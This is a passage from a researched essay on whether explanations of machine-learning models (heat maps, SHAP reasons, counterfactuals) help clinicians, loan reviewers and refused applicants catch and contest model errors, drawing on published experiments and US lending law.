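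The heat map led the researchers to suspect that the classifier relied on the tag, so they tested this by editing pictures. Removing the tag greatly lowered the classifier's "horse" score but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The only outside knowledge the researchers needed was that a tag isn't part of a horse.

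The neural network also had a fault, which was harder to see. It accepted only square images, so the software padded the others at the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use this padding as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed the fault when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes. They found it only when a program grouped the heat maps by similarity and the aeroplane maps fell into clearly separate groups. When they changed the padding method, the network's output changed a lot.

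The same program sorted the first classifier's horse maps into four groups: horse and rider, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. A person still has to decide which of these are faults. Relying on hurdles may be harmless in a photo library, but it would be dangerous in a system that warns drivers about loose horses.

### What the asthma rule took to recognise

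The pneumonia model required more specialised knowledge. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) traces the problem to a large project in the mid-1990s, which trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

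A less accurate system in the same project produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowered the risk of death. The project team recognised that this was an effect of the intensive care asthma patients received, and reasoned that if the rule-based system had learned the pattern, the neural networks surely had too. They knew how to correct the networks for asthma, but could not know what else might need correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more aggressive treatment. The team therefore chose logistic regression, in which they could simply change the weight on asthma.

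The warning came from a different model trained on the same records, not from explaining the neural networks. What it revealed was a fact about the records. The case is a good argument for training a readable model alongside a complex one, even when the complex one will be deployed. It is weaker evidence about post-hoc explanations.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on data from the same project, covering 14,199 patients, and the asthma pattern appeared again. The model also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care, but say that this needs further investigation. Other odd features had more mundane causes. The heart rate curve looked strange because the records gave a value of 0 to the 91 per cent of patients whose heart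 rate was normal or unmeasured. A reader couldn't tell from the curves alone which surprises were dangerous.

Testing on held-back patients wouldn't have exposed the asthma problem, because the asthma patients among them had received the same intensive care. The pattern makes predictions more accurate as long as hospitals keep treating asthma patients this way. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the same model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. Recognising the fault therefore required knowing how the hospital planned to use the predictions. In an earlier talk, *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) asked what other bad patterns the readable rules had missed, which cannot be determined from those rules or the later curves.

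### Planting a cue to see whether anyone finds it

Researchers report the faults they find, but nobody knows how many they miss. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore planted faults in the training data themselves. In a set of X-rays of children's hands, they added a hospital tag to every training image from the youngest age group, so that a network could learn to recognise that group by the tag. In other versions, the cue was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

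To check whether a network had learned the cue, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes and counted how often the network switched its answer to the class linked with the cue. They called a network faulty if it switched more than 85 per cent of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10 per cent of the time for every cue and class.

They then compared heat maps using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays (SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of an image):

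| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, image with tag, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, image with tag, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty against normal network, images without tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

When a reviewer already suspects the tag and picks images that contain it, the heat maps do highlight it (top row), but they also highlight it when the network ignores it (second row). Tests with scrambled networks showed that some of these methods respond to sharp, bright objects like the tag whether or not the network uses them. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test the network by removing the tag, but it is not enough to conclude that the network relies on it.

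The bottom row represents a reviewer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heat maps would give such a reviewer no warning. Their conclusion is convincing for guided backpropagation, because the two networks' maps looked much the same. For the other methods the maps differed a good deal, and the numbers are harder to interpret. Two separately trained networks might produce different maps even if neither had a fault, and a real reviewer has no normal network to compare with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. But even if the maps contain a trace of the fault, a reviewer who has only the faulty network must still be able to recognise it.

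None of the attribution methods revealed that the model relied on the blur in the background, and the reviewer's prior knowledge made little difference. A heat map can highlight the background, but it can't show that the blur influenced the prediction.

The researchers could discover the horse classifier's reliance on the source tag without suspecting it beforehand because they looked at pictures that contained it. With a tag on a fifth of horse pictures, a random sample of ten would include at least one tagged picture about 89 per cent of the time. The researchers would probably have missed a much rarer cue.

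Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use. The researchers told only some participants about possible false cues. They tested SmoothGrad heat maps, a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction, and TCAV, which measures how much the predictions depend on a concept the user defines in advance, such as "tag". The table gives the median rating, from 1 (definitely don't use it) to 5 (definitely use it).

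| Explanation | Faulty, not told | Faulty, told | Normal, not told | Normal, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Explanations made people more hesitant about the faulty model, even when nobody had warned them. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and an engineer who feels neutral about a model may still release it. Only the group that had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. TCAV can test only for concepts that someone has thought to define, so engineers can use it only to check for problems they already suspect.

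*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026) accepts that such explanations may not reliably detect false cues, but argues that they can still help doctors tell right outputs from wrong ones. Testing this second use requires different experiments.

### Trust, reliance and catching errors

Someone who oversees an AI system usually sees one output at a time and has to accept or overrule it. An explanation might change how much they trust the system, how often they follow it, or how well they distinguish good advice from bad. An invented example shows why these need separate measurements. A lender's model makes 1,000 decisions, of which 900 are right, and two loan officers review them all:

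| | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions corrected (of 100) | 40 | 30 |
| Right decisions overturned (of 900) | 45 | 18 |
| Right decisions after review | 895 | 912 |

The second officer is more accurate overall but catches fewer errors, because they follow the model more often. If explanations turned the first officer into the second, they would appear to help in a study that measured only accuracy, but they would have made the officer worse at the job of catching errors. The first officer is preferable if letting a wrong decision through does more than 2.7 times as much harm as overturning a right one.

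Trust is the easiest of these to measure. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between trust and explainability. But how much people say they rely on a system only roughly predicts how much they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, stated reliance accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often people followed the AI's advice. Stated reliance was higher among people who made more use of the explanations and lower among those who made more use of the evidence itself.

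*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) had clinicians make estimates alone, then with a model's predictions, then with explanations as well. The explanations didn't significantly change how much the clinicians relied on the model or said they trusted it. Their confidence rose, but for some this may only have been because they were doing the task for the third time.

### People who could read the whole model

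In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed people the model itself, so an unfaithful explanation method could not be the reason if the explanations failed to help. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some saw its coefficients and others saw it as a black box, but all saw the same apartments and predictions.

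People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it. However, they followed it no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs. Following it more closely would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were.

The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's prediction was far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. People who could see the model's coefficients could have worked this out, yet they corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't see them. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices closer to the US average. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with a model made smaller errors than the model but larger errors than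 people who had no model, and seeing the coefficients made their estimates worse.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. The difference essentially disappeared when they added a note saying the apartment was unusual, which supports this explanation. People who saw the coefficients also corrected the model better in an experiment where they had to estimate every price before seeing the model's estimate. Both remedies are easy to apply, and neither adds information about how the model works.

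These participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and doctors might be expected to do better with X-rays.

### Doctors and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran a randomised study with 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Without AI, they were right 73.0 per cent of the time. They then saw predictions from ordinary models and from deliberately biased ones, and half of them also got heat maps. Adding the reported changes to the 73.0 per cent gives these accuracies:

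| | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Jabbour, one of the researchers, told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that the team had meant these explanations to be obviously wrong and expected clinicians to notice.

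The heat maps' benefit with the biased models was 2.3 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the study can't rule out that heat maps undo more than half of the damage, or that they add to it. Even with heat maps, clinicians using the biased models did much worse than clinicians with no AI. The study was also an online survey, and its participants were younger than clinicians in general.

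*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021) found a similar problem when clinicians chose antidepressants. They chose correctly 35.7 per cent of the time without a recommendation, but only 26.2 per cent of the time with a wrong recommendation explained by a list of features. When the recommendation was right, the type of explanation had no detectable effect on their accuracy.

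### Do written explanations work better?

A language model can explain a diagnosis in sentences, which may be easier to check than a heat map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 20 cases to 101 US radiologists. One group worked alone. The others received output from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three forms: a plain answer, a list of five possible diagnoses, or an answer with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who got the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got the plain answer.

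This is one of the strongest results in favour of explanations, and Spitzer and colleagues attribute it to doctors becoming better at spotting errors. Their figures on reliance don't fit that account very well. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, 30.4 per cent of radiologists shown the reasoning followed the diagnosis, compared with 30.6 per cent of those shown the plain answer and 80.0 per cent of those shown the list. The reasoning group was more willing to accept correct diagnoses, especially when the accompanying text contained mistakes.

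GPT-4 also gave the right diagnosis in 80 per cent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning, against 75 per cent when it didn't, so the group shown the reasoning had better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, the reasoning still had an advantage. When they kept only cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant effect, though they note that this excluded the cases where its help made the most difference. With 20 cases, the figures for wrong advice depend on only four or five diagnoses in each of these two groups.

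In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 participants judge used-car prices with an AI that combined an assessment of photographs with an assessment of the car's specifications. The researchers chose cars for which the AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the AI was right, but seeing it made participants follow the AI more. Seeing disagreement didn't change their decisions. Written explanations improved participants' accuracy by making them follow the AI more in general, so its errors were no easier to detect.

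### The evidence taken together

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments from 27 articles. People given an AI's predictions and explanations did better than people given no help. But in comparisons involving 7,706 participants, people given both did little better than people given only the predictions, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The type of explanation (attribution, counterfactual or example) made no significant difference.

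Reviews in medicine sound more positive. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnostic performance. Many of these compared doctors before and after AI help, so the benefit may have come from the predictions rather than the explanations. In one example, accuracy rose from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent with an AI system that included SmoothGrad heat maps, but this comparison can't show what the heat maps contributed.

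Some studies have isolated the effect of explanations and found a benefit. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with predictions alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) describes another experiment in which clinicians with explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

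The difference may depend on whether the person can check what the explanation points to. If a heat map marks a spot on the lung, the radiologist can look there for a lesion. If it marks the ribs, the radiologist has to work out how the model is using them, which most doctors aren't trained to do. Research that Mishra and colleagues review is consistent with this. It found that people's ability to verify a claim for themselves predicted reliance better than the presence of an explanation did.

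### Noticing unfair decisions

A model that diagnoses pneumonia because a patient is old treats older people differently, so Jabbour and colleagues' study also tests whether explanations protect people from bias. The study measured diagnoses and didn't establish how many clinicians noticed the bias. Clinicians who noticed it may still have failed to correct for it, like the participants in Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment.

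Someone who reviews single cases would also have trouble noticing unfairness, because they can't see what the model would have predicted for a younger patient with the same lungs. A matched pair of cases would reveal the unfairness, as would a table of error rates by age, which the hospital could prepare before any doctor used the system.

### Oversight as a legal duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interpret its output and override it. In its guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration asks developers of medical AI to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Both requests are reasonable, but the experiments show that a company can provide all of this and still have overseers who miss most of the errors that matter, so supplying explanations shouldn't count as proof that oversight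 works.

Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, were questioning the value of putting a human in the loop and suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important. This fits the evidence on bias, because a bank that answers for its overall results has a reason to compare approval rates between groups, which a loan officer approving one application at a time can't do.

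There is still a good case for individual review. When a plain diagnosis and its accompanying text were both wrong, Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists rejected the diagnosis about 70 per cent of the time. A doctor may also know things that the records leave out, such as why asthma patients survived. And a refused applicant has an interest in putting their case to a person, even one whose decisions are no more accurate than the model's. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. That counts against using reviewers to raise average accuracy, but less against using them to stop rare and serious errors, where the first loan officer's habits would be worthwhile despite their drawbacks.

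To catch more errors, an organisation can have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's, and flag cases unlike those in the training data, as the apartment experiments suggest. This takes more of the reviewers' time, which may remove much of the saving that made the system attractive.

The organisation can also test whether its oversight works by adding known errors to the reviewers' queue, with safeguards so that none of them affects a real person. If reviewers catch 40 out of 100, their true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 30 and 50 per cent. A regulator could ask for this figure instead of a description of the explanation software. But the organisation can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, so a high score wouldn't show that its reviewers would have caught the asthma rule.

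## Do the reasons given for a refused loan reflect the model, and can the applicant use them?

Refused applicants can also catch a model's errors, and they have more reason to look for them than a reviewer with a long queue. They know their own finances, but they can't see the model or other applicants' files. In the United States, they get an adverse action notice, which states the creditor's principal reasons for refusing them.

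### The duty to give reasons

Congress added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, and Regulation B sets out the details. The creditor must either state its specific reasons or tell applicants that they have a right to them. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which Shanklin and colleagues examine, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A creditor with a scoring system may give only factors that the system scored, so it can't cite low income if the model had no input for income. It also may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.

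Under the interpretation, creditors don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of credit history" can be a complete reason. They can also choose their own method for selecting reasons. In the two examples the interpretation gives, the creditor compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average, either among all applicants or among those at or slightly above the passing score, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls.

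Congress required creditors to explain refusals because it expected this to reduce discrimination and wanted applicants to be able to correct errors or improve their position. Shanklin and colleagues note that the requirement mainly deters direct discrimination, where a creditor would have to lie to hide its real reason. It does little to deter discrimination through proxies. The lender that refuses everyone with a short history could send every refused applicant an accurate notice while approving 60 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another.

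### What US regulators now say

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, said in a 2022 circular that lenders must give applicants accurate reasons even when a complex algorithm makes the decision. In 2025 it withdrew that circular and a related one from 2023, along with much of its other guidance. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the withdrawal changed neither the statute nor the official interpretation, so the duty still applies to lenders that use machine learning.

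A CFPB rule published in April 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a neutral-looking practice could count as discrimination because of its results for a protected group. Lenders must still give reasons for a refusal, and they still may not treat people differently because of a protected attribute. But group comparisons that could expose a proxy for such an attribute now have less legal force.

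The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, has also issued guidance. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026) is a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI, which it calls "super intelligence". Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, reported that under the framework, examiners should not treat AI as a unique risk but should consider how a bank uses it and how large and complex the bank is. The framework isn't legally binding, but banks usually follow such guidance closely.

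Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, objects that the framework ignores the risk of a model rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. The audits would probably add more, because Regulation B already entitles refused applicants to reasons, regardless of what the OCC's examiners look for.

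### How a lender computes the reasons

A points score makes it easy to compare an applicant with others, because each factor has its own points. In a model with interactions, someone has to decide how to divide a joint effect among the factors. Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for this, and the bank later filed a patent application for it.

One method combines related inputs, such as several measures of credit history, into factors that an applicant would recognise. It then runs the SHAP calculation using the profile of one approved applicant as the reference, in place of a population. This gives each factor a baseline Shapley value, and the lender reports the factors with the largest values.

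The made-up credit model shows how much depends on the reference. It refuses only people with both a short history and high card use, whose risk is 0.7. The table gives each factor's share of the difference in risk between such an applicant and various references. (Nair and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds of default instead of the risk itself, which produces the same rankings here.)

| The refused applicant compared with | Short history | High card use |
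|---|---|---|
| An approved applicant with neither mark | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| An approved applicant with high card use only | 0.50 | 0 |
| An approved applicant with a short history only | 0 | 0.40 |
| A population where half have each mark | 0.2125 | 0.1625 |
| A population where 90% have a short history and 10% have high card use | 0.0365 | 0.3465 |

In the last row, almost none of the refusal is attributed to a short history because nearly everyone has one. The leading reason changes from history to card use, although the model, the applicant and the decision are the same as in the row above. If a lender expanded into a market of young borrowers, its reasons could change in this way without any change to the model.

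All five rows are correct calculations, so checking the lender's arithmetic wouldn't show which one to use. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the notice narrows the choice. The applicant wants to know why they fell short of approval, which supports using a reference close to the approval threshold. Wells Fargo's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

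Even then, the lender has some choice over which approved applicant to use as the reference. The one closest to the threshold of 0.5 has a risk of 0.3, and their only risk factor is a short credit history, so that comparison makes card use the sole reason. The applicant whose only risk factor is high card use has a risk of 0.2, not much further away, and that comparison makes credit history the sole reason. The lender could report both reasons here, but with dozens of factors and room for only a few reasons, it could pick the reference that gives the least embarrassing list. Requiring lenders to fix and record their references in advance would make that harder.

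### How often does the reference change the reason?

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, compared a fitted model's reasons for refusing loans with the reasons a perfectly accurate model would give. They used simulated credit records and gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They could calculate the perfect model's reasons because they had written the rule that generated the simulated defaults. The two models had the same leading reason for 93 per cent of refused applicants.

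The choice of comparison group mattered more. Sudjianto and Burakov compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. They chose the 50 either at random or by similarity to the applicant, measured by how often the trees put both in the same final branch. Switching between the two methods changed the leading reason for 32 per cent of applicants.

One of these applicants had recently been more than 90 days late on an account and was using 53 per cent of a revolving limit of about $31,000. The contributions to the score gap, in log odds, were:

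| Factor | Compared with random near-passers | Compared with similar near-passers |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Age of credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total gap, including other factors | 1.76 | 1.75 |

On average, the random group used as much of their credit limits as the applicant did, but many had never paid late, so late payments stood out. Everyone in the similar group had paid late at some point, but they used only 27 per cent of their limits, so credit use stood out. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the reasons changed so much, and most applicants' reasons change less. They don't say which group is right, because they regard that as a matter of policy.

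File age ranks second against the random group, so a notice with two reasons would include it, even though this applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. The applicant would surely take it for a mistake, or conclude that 24 years was too short. But the simulated rule treats newer files as safer when credit use is high, so the long history did raise the score. The reason is faithful to the model but still likely to mislead, because Regulation B doesn't require the lender to say whether the file was too old or too new. "Revolving credit" is also vague, because it covers the limit, the balance and the share used, and the calculation doesn't separate them.

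### A reason for the score and a reason to expect default

Applicants may read a reason as a statement about themselves, that their card use makes them likely to default. Sudjianto and Burakov separate this from the factor's contribution to the score. They define the conditional weight of evidence of factor *j* as

$$W_j(x) = \operatorname{logit} P(\text{default} \mid x) - \operatorname{logit} P(\text{default} \mid x_{-j})$$

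where *x* is the whole credit record, $x_{-j}$ is the record without that factor, and logit converts a probability into log odds. Suppose that 10 per cent of people whose records match the applicant's in everything except revolving credit default. Among those whose revolving credit matches too, 20 per cent do. The odds have risen from 1 in 9 to 1 in 4, a factor of 2.25, so the weight of evidence is log 2.25, or 0.81.

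A factor can account for much of a score gap but add little evidence beyond the other factors. Among refused applicants in the simulation, revolving credit contributed 0.42 to the gap on average, but its weight of evidence was only 0.19 because late payments and recent credit inquiries already reflected much of the same financial stress. In the extreme case, where two inputs record the same missed payment, each adds nothing once the other is known, though the missed payment may be very informative. A notice can therefore describe accurately what the model scored without establishing that the named factor makes this applicant a worse risk than the rest of the file already indicated.

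### Reasons that act together

Interactions between features cause a problem that no choice of reference solves. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to an applicant's log odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, independently of other features. The baseline Shapley calculation assigns 2 each to short history and high card use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries and omits the combination with the largest effect.

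Now suppose the applicant is 3.5 above the cutoff. Correcting either the card use or the history alone would remove the whole 4 and reverse the refusal, but correcting only the late payments or only the inquiries wouldn't. If the lender had recorded the card balance wrongly, this notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone would solve the problem in this case but give wrong results in others. For example, if either of two marks triggers a penalty and an applicant has both, removing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear to matter.

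The explanation tools that companies sell to lenders are also hard to test without a settled way to rank joint causes. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a 2023 study of consumer lending by the research organisation FinRegLab with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, tested such tools using different criteria from those that Shanklin and colleagues analyse. The choice of criteria can change the result, as in the earlier example. If a tester changes both reported factors together, late payments and inquiries do better than the interacting pair, because the log odds fall by 5.5 instead of 4. If the tester changes one factor at a time, the interacting pair does better. A vendor could truthfully advertise a good result for either pair, so a lender should ask which test its tool passed.

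### What would count as a wrong decision?

A notice that leads someone to pay down a credit card provides recourse, a way to get a better decision next time. Recourse treats the refusal as correct, while contesting the refusal means arguing that it was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) sets out several ways a refusal can be wrong, all judged by the lender's own standards.

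The lender wants to approve people who will repay. It can't observe this in advance, so the best it can do is approve people whose probability of repaying, given the true facts in their file, is above a chosen threshold τ. What it actually does is approve when

$$\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the model's estimate of that probability and $\tilde{x}$ is the file as recorded. Either may be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues arrange the possible complaints in four levels, with the strongest at the top:

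| Level | What the applicant would have to show | Evidence that might show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | They would have repaid | Facts that the model never considered |
| Epistemic contestability | Their true file warrants approval at the lender's threshold | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about some similar applicant | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
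| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for some similar applicant | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

A refusal can be right at one of the top two levels and wrong at the other, even when the model and the data contain no mistakes. If the credit model's estimate of a 0.7 probability of default is right, 30 of every 100 people refused for having both marks would have repaid. The lender has misjudged each of the 30, but nothing in their files separates them from the other 70, so every refusal is correct given the files. No explanation of the model can help these 30 people, because the model has processed their files correctly.

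### Errors somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, for three common explanation methods, exposing something absurd in the model's behaviour establishes at most that the model makes an error on some input close to the applicant's, even when the applicant is right about what is absurd. This limits the long-held hope that applicants could use such absurdities to contest decisions.

An applicant refused on an income of £30,000 may learn from a counterfactual explanation that £30,100 would have been enough. If people this similar should get the same decision, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval. Similar people also shouldn't always get the same decision. A lender can reasonably approve an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. Any cutoff will also separate some nearly identical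 applicants.

LIME's explanation can conflict with a rule about the direction of an effect, for example by showing that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval when the risk should rise with the amount. If LIME's linear formula fits the model closely enough that its average squared error is smaller than the variance that the loan amount produces in the formula, the model's probability must be wrong for some case nearby. This result is even weaker than the counterfactual's, because the true and estimated probabilities may lie on the same side of the threshold, in which case every decision nearby could still be right.

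An anchor can conflict with a belief about what should be sufficient for a decision. An applicant may think that a very high salary should secure a loan, while the anchor shows that an unstable job history leads to refusal in 95 per cent of nearby cases. If more than 5 per cent of nearby cases combine the high salary with the unstable job history, the model must refuse some of them, which breaks the applicant's rule. But the rule may have exceptions, since heavy debts can outweigh a high salary, and any wrong decision may concern a different applicant.

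Almost every model makes errors somewhere, so a lender could concede the point and let the refusal stand.

### Three stronger kinds of evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues think that evidence from outside the usual explanation methods gives better grounds for reversing a decision. One kind is disagreement between equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start it, so a lender that repeated it could get models that perform about equally well overall but differ on individual applicants. Suppose the lender trained 100 models this way, and 30 would approve an applicant whom the other 70 would refuse. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong about this applicant. In general, if a share *a* of the models approves, the probability that training produces a model that misjudges the applicant is at least the smaller of *a*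 and 1 − *a*.

This bound gives the chance of a wrong decision before anyone knows which model the process will produce. Once the model in use has refused the applicant, the chance that the refusal is wrong depends on how likely approval was to be the right answer, which can't be determined by counting models. The bound also assumes that the recorded data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. Still, a 70–30 split is a strong argument for having a person look at the file, and the split is specific to this applicant.

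Only the lender can produce this evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to tell applicants how much equally good models disagree about them. They also want lenders to sample those models at random, without regard to the applicant's file, so that a lender can't pick a set that agrees.

The case is simpler when the data are wrong. A credit file may include a court record that belongs to someone with the same name, or list one debt twice. If the applicant proves the true values and the model would approve them, the lender can defend its refusal only by doubting its own model. In the two-feature credit model, if the lender had recorded low card use as high for an applicant with a short history, correcting the error would lower the model's output from 0.7 to 0.3. If a false entry made no difference to the outcome, the applicant could demand a correction but not a loan.

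To use this evidence, applicants need to see the data the lender used. Freiesleben and colleagues would also give them limited "what-if" access, so that they could enter the corrected values and see the result. A list of principal reasons is a poor substitute because it would point to an incorrect entry in the data only by luck, and it may leave out the entry that matters most, as the example of joint causes showed.

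The third kind of evidence is facts the model has no input for. In Freiesleben and colleagues' example, a student accused of cheating produces drafts and a version history showing how they wrote the essay. A self-employed loan applicant might have a signed contract for the next three years. Such facts can show that an applicant would probably have repaid, even though the model's prediction was right for people with the same file. They can help only if someone at the lender has the authority to consider them.

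### What counterfactuals can still do

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, defend counterfactuals with qualifications. They require less than Freiesleben and colleagues do, because they hold that evidence makes a decision contestable if it shows a serious possibility of error and so justifies a review, even if it wouldn't justify a reversal by itself.

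Their best case is discrimination. If a rejected job applicant learns that they would have got an interview had they been white, with everything else unchanged, this may be enough to demand that the employer revoke the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues' theorems don't exclude this, because they concern mistakes about who will repay. A decision that depends on race is objectionable even if it predicts repayment correctly, so the applicant doesn't need to prove an error. This seems right, but it helps little in lending when the model has no input for race. Changing only an applicant's race would then never change the decision, even if credit history were acting as a proxy for race.

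Counterfactuals can also show people which assumption to challenge. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a man because he is vegan, presumably since vegan diets are often low in iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood condition that in his case leaves him with too much iron, so this reasoning doesn't apply to him. His diagnosis, which the model didn't take into account, is the evidence against the prediction. The counterfactual helped him see how the diagnosis was relevant, although he also needed to know something about iron and fatigue.

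Huang and Grote agree that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. An applicant who was refused a mortgage because of a miscalculated debt-to-income ratio would discover the mistake only if the lender happened to send the counterfactual about that ratio. The lender could more easily show applicants their records and ask whether the records are correct.

Choosing which counterfactuals to give is also a problem in discrimination cases. An applicant might have succeeded had they been a white man, even if being white or being a man alone wouldn't have been enough, so attributes have to be checked in combination. For five attributes with one alternative value each, that takes 31 counterfactuals. The attributes that matter for a complaint, such as race or age, are mostly ones people can't change, so a lender that sends only advice applicants can act on will leave them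 out. Lenders may also prefer not to send evidence against themselves.

Huang and Grote would therefore let applicants choose which changes to their files to test on the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the model. Each applicant could test only a limited number of changes, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private data. Case workers would be expensive, and Huang and Grote leave open how much expense is justified. But they think counterfactuals are unlikely to be enough without this kind of support.

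### What lawyers expect from an explanation

State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, showed legal experts explanations from an imaginary bank that refuses loans when the predicted risk is too high. The explanations included SHAP values, counterfactuals and if-then rules. Nine experts completed a questionnaire as if they were the bank's legal consultant, and the researchers also held six interviews.

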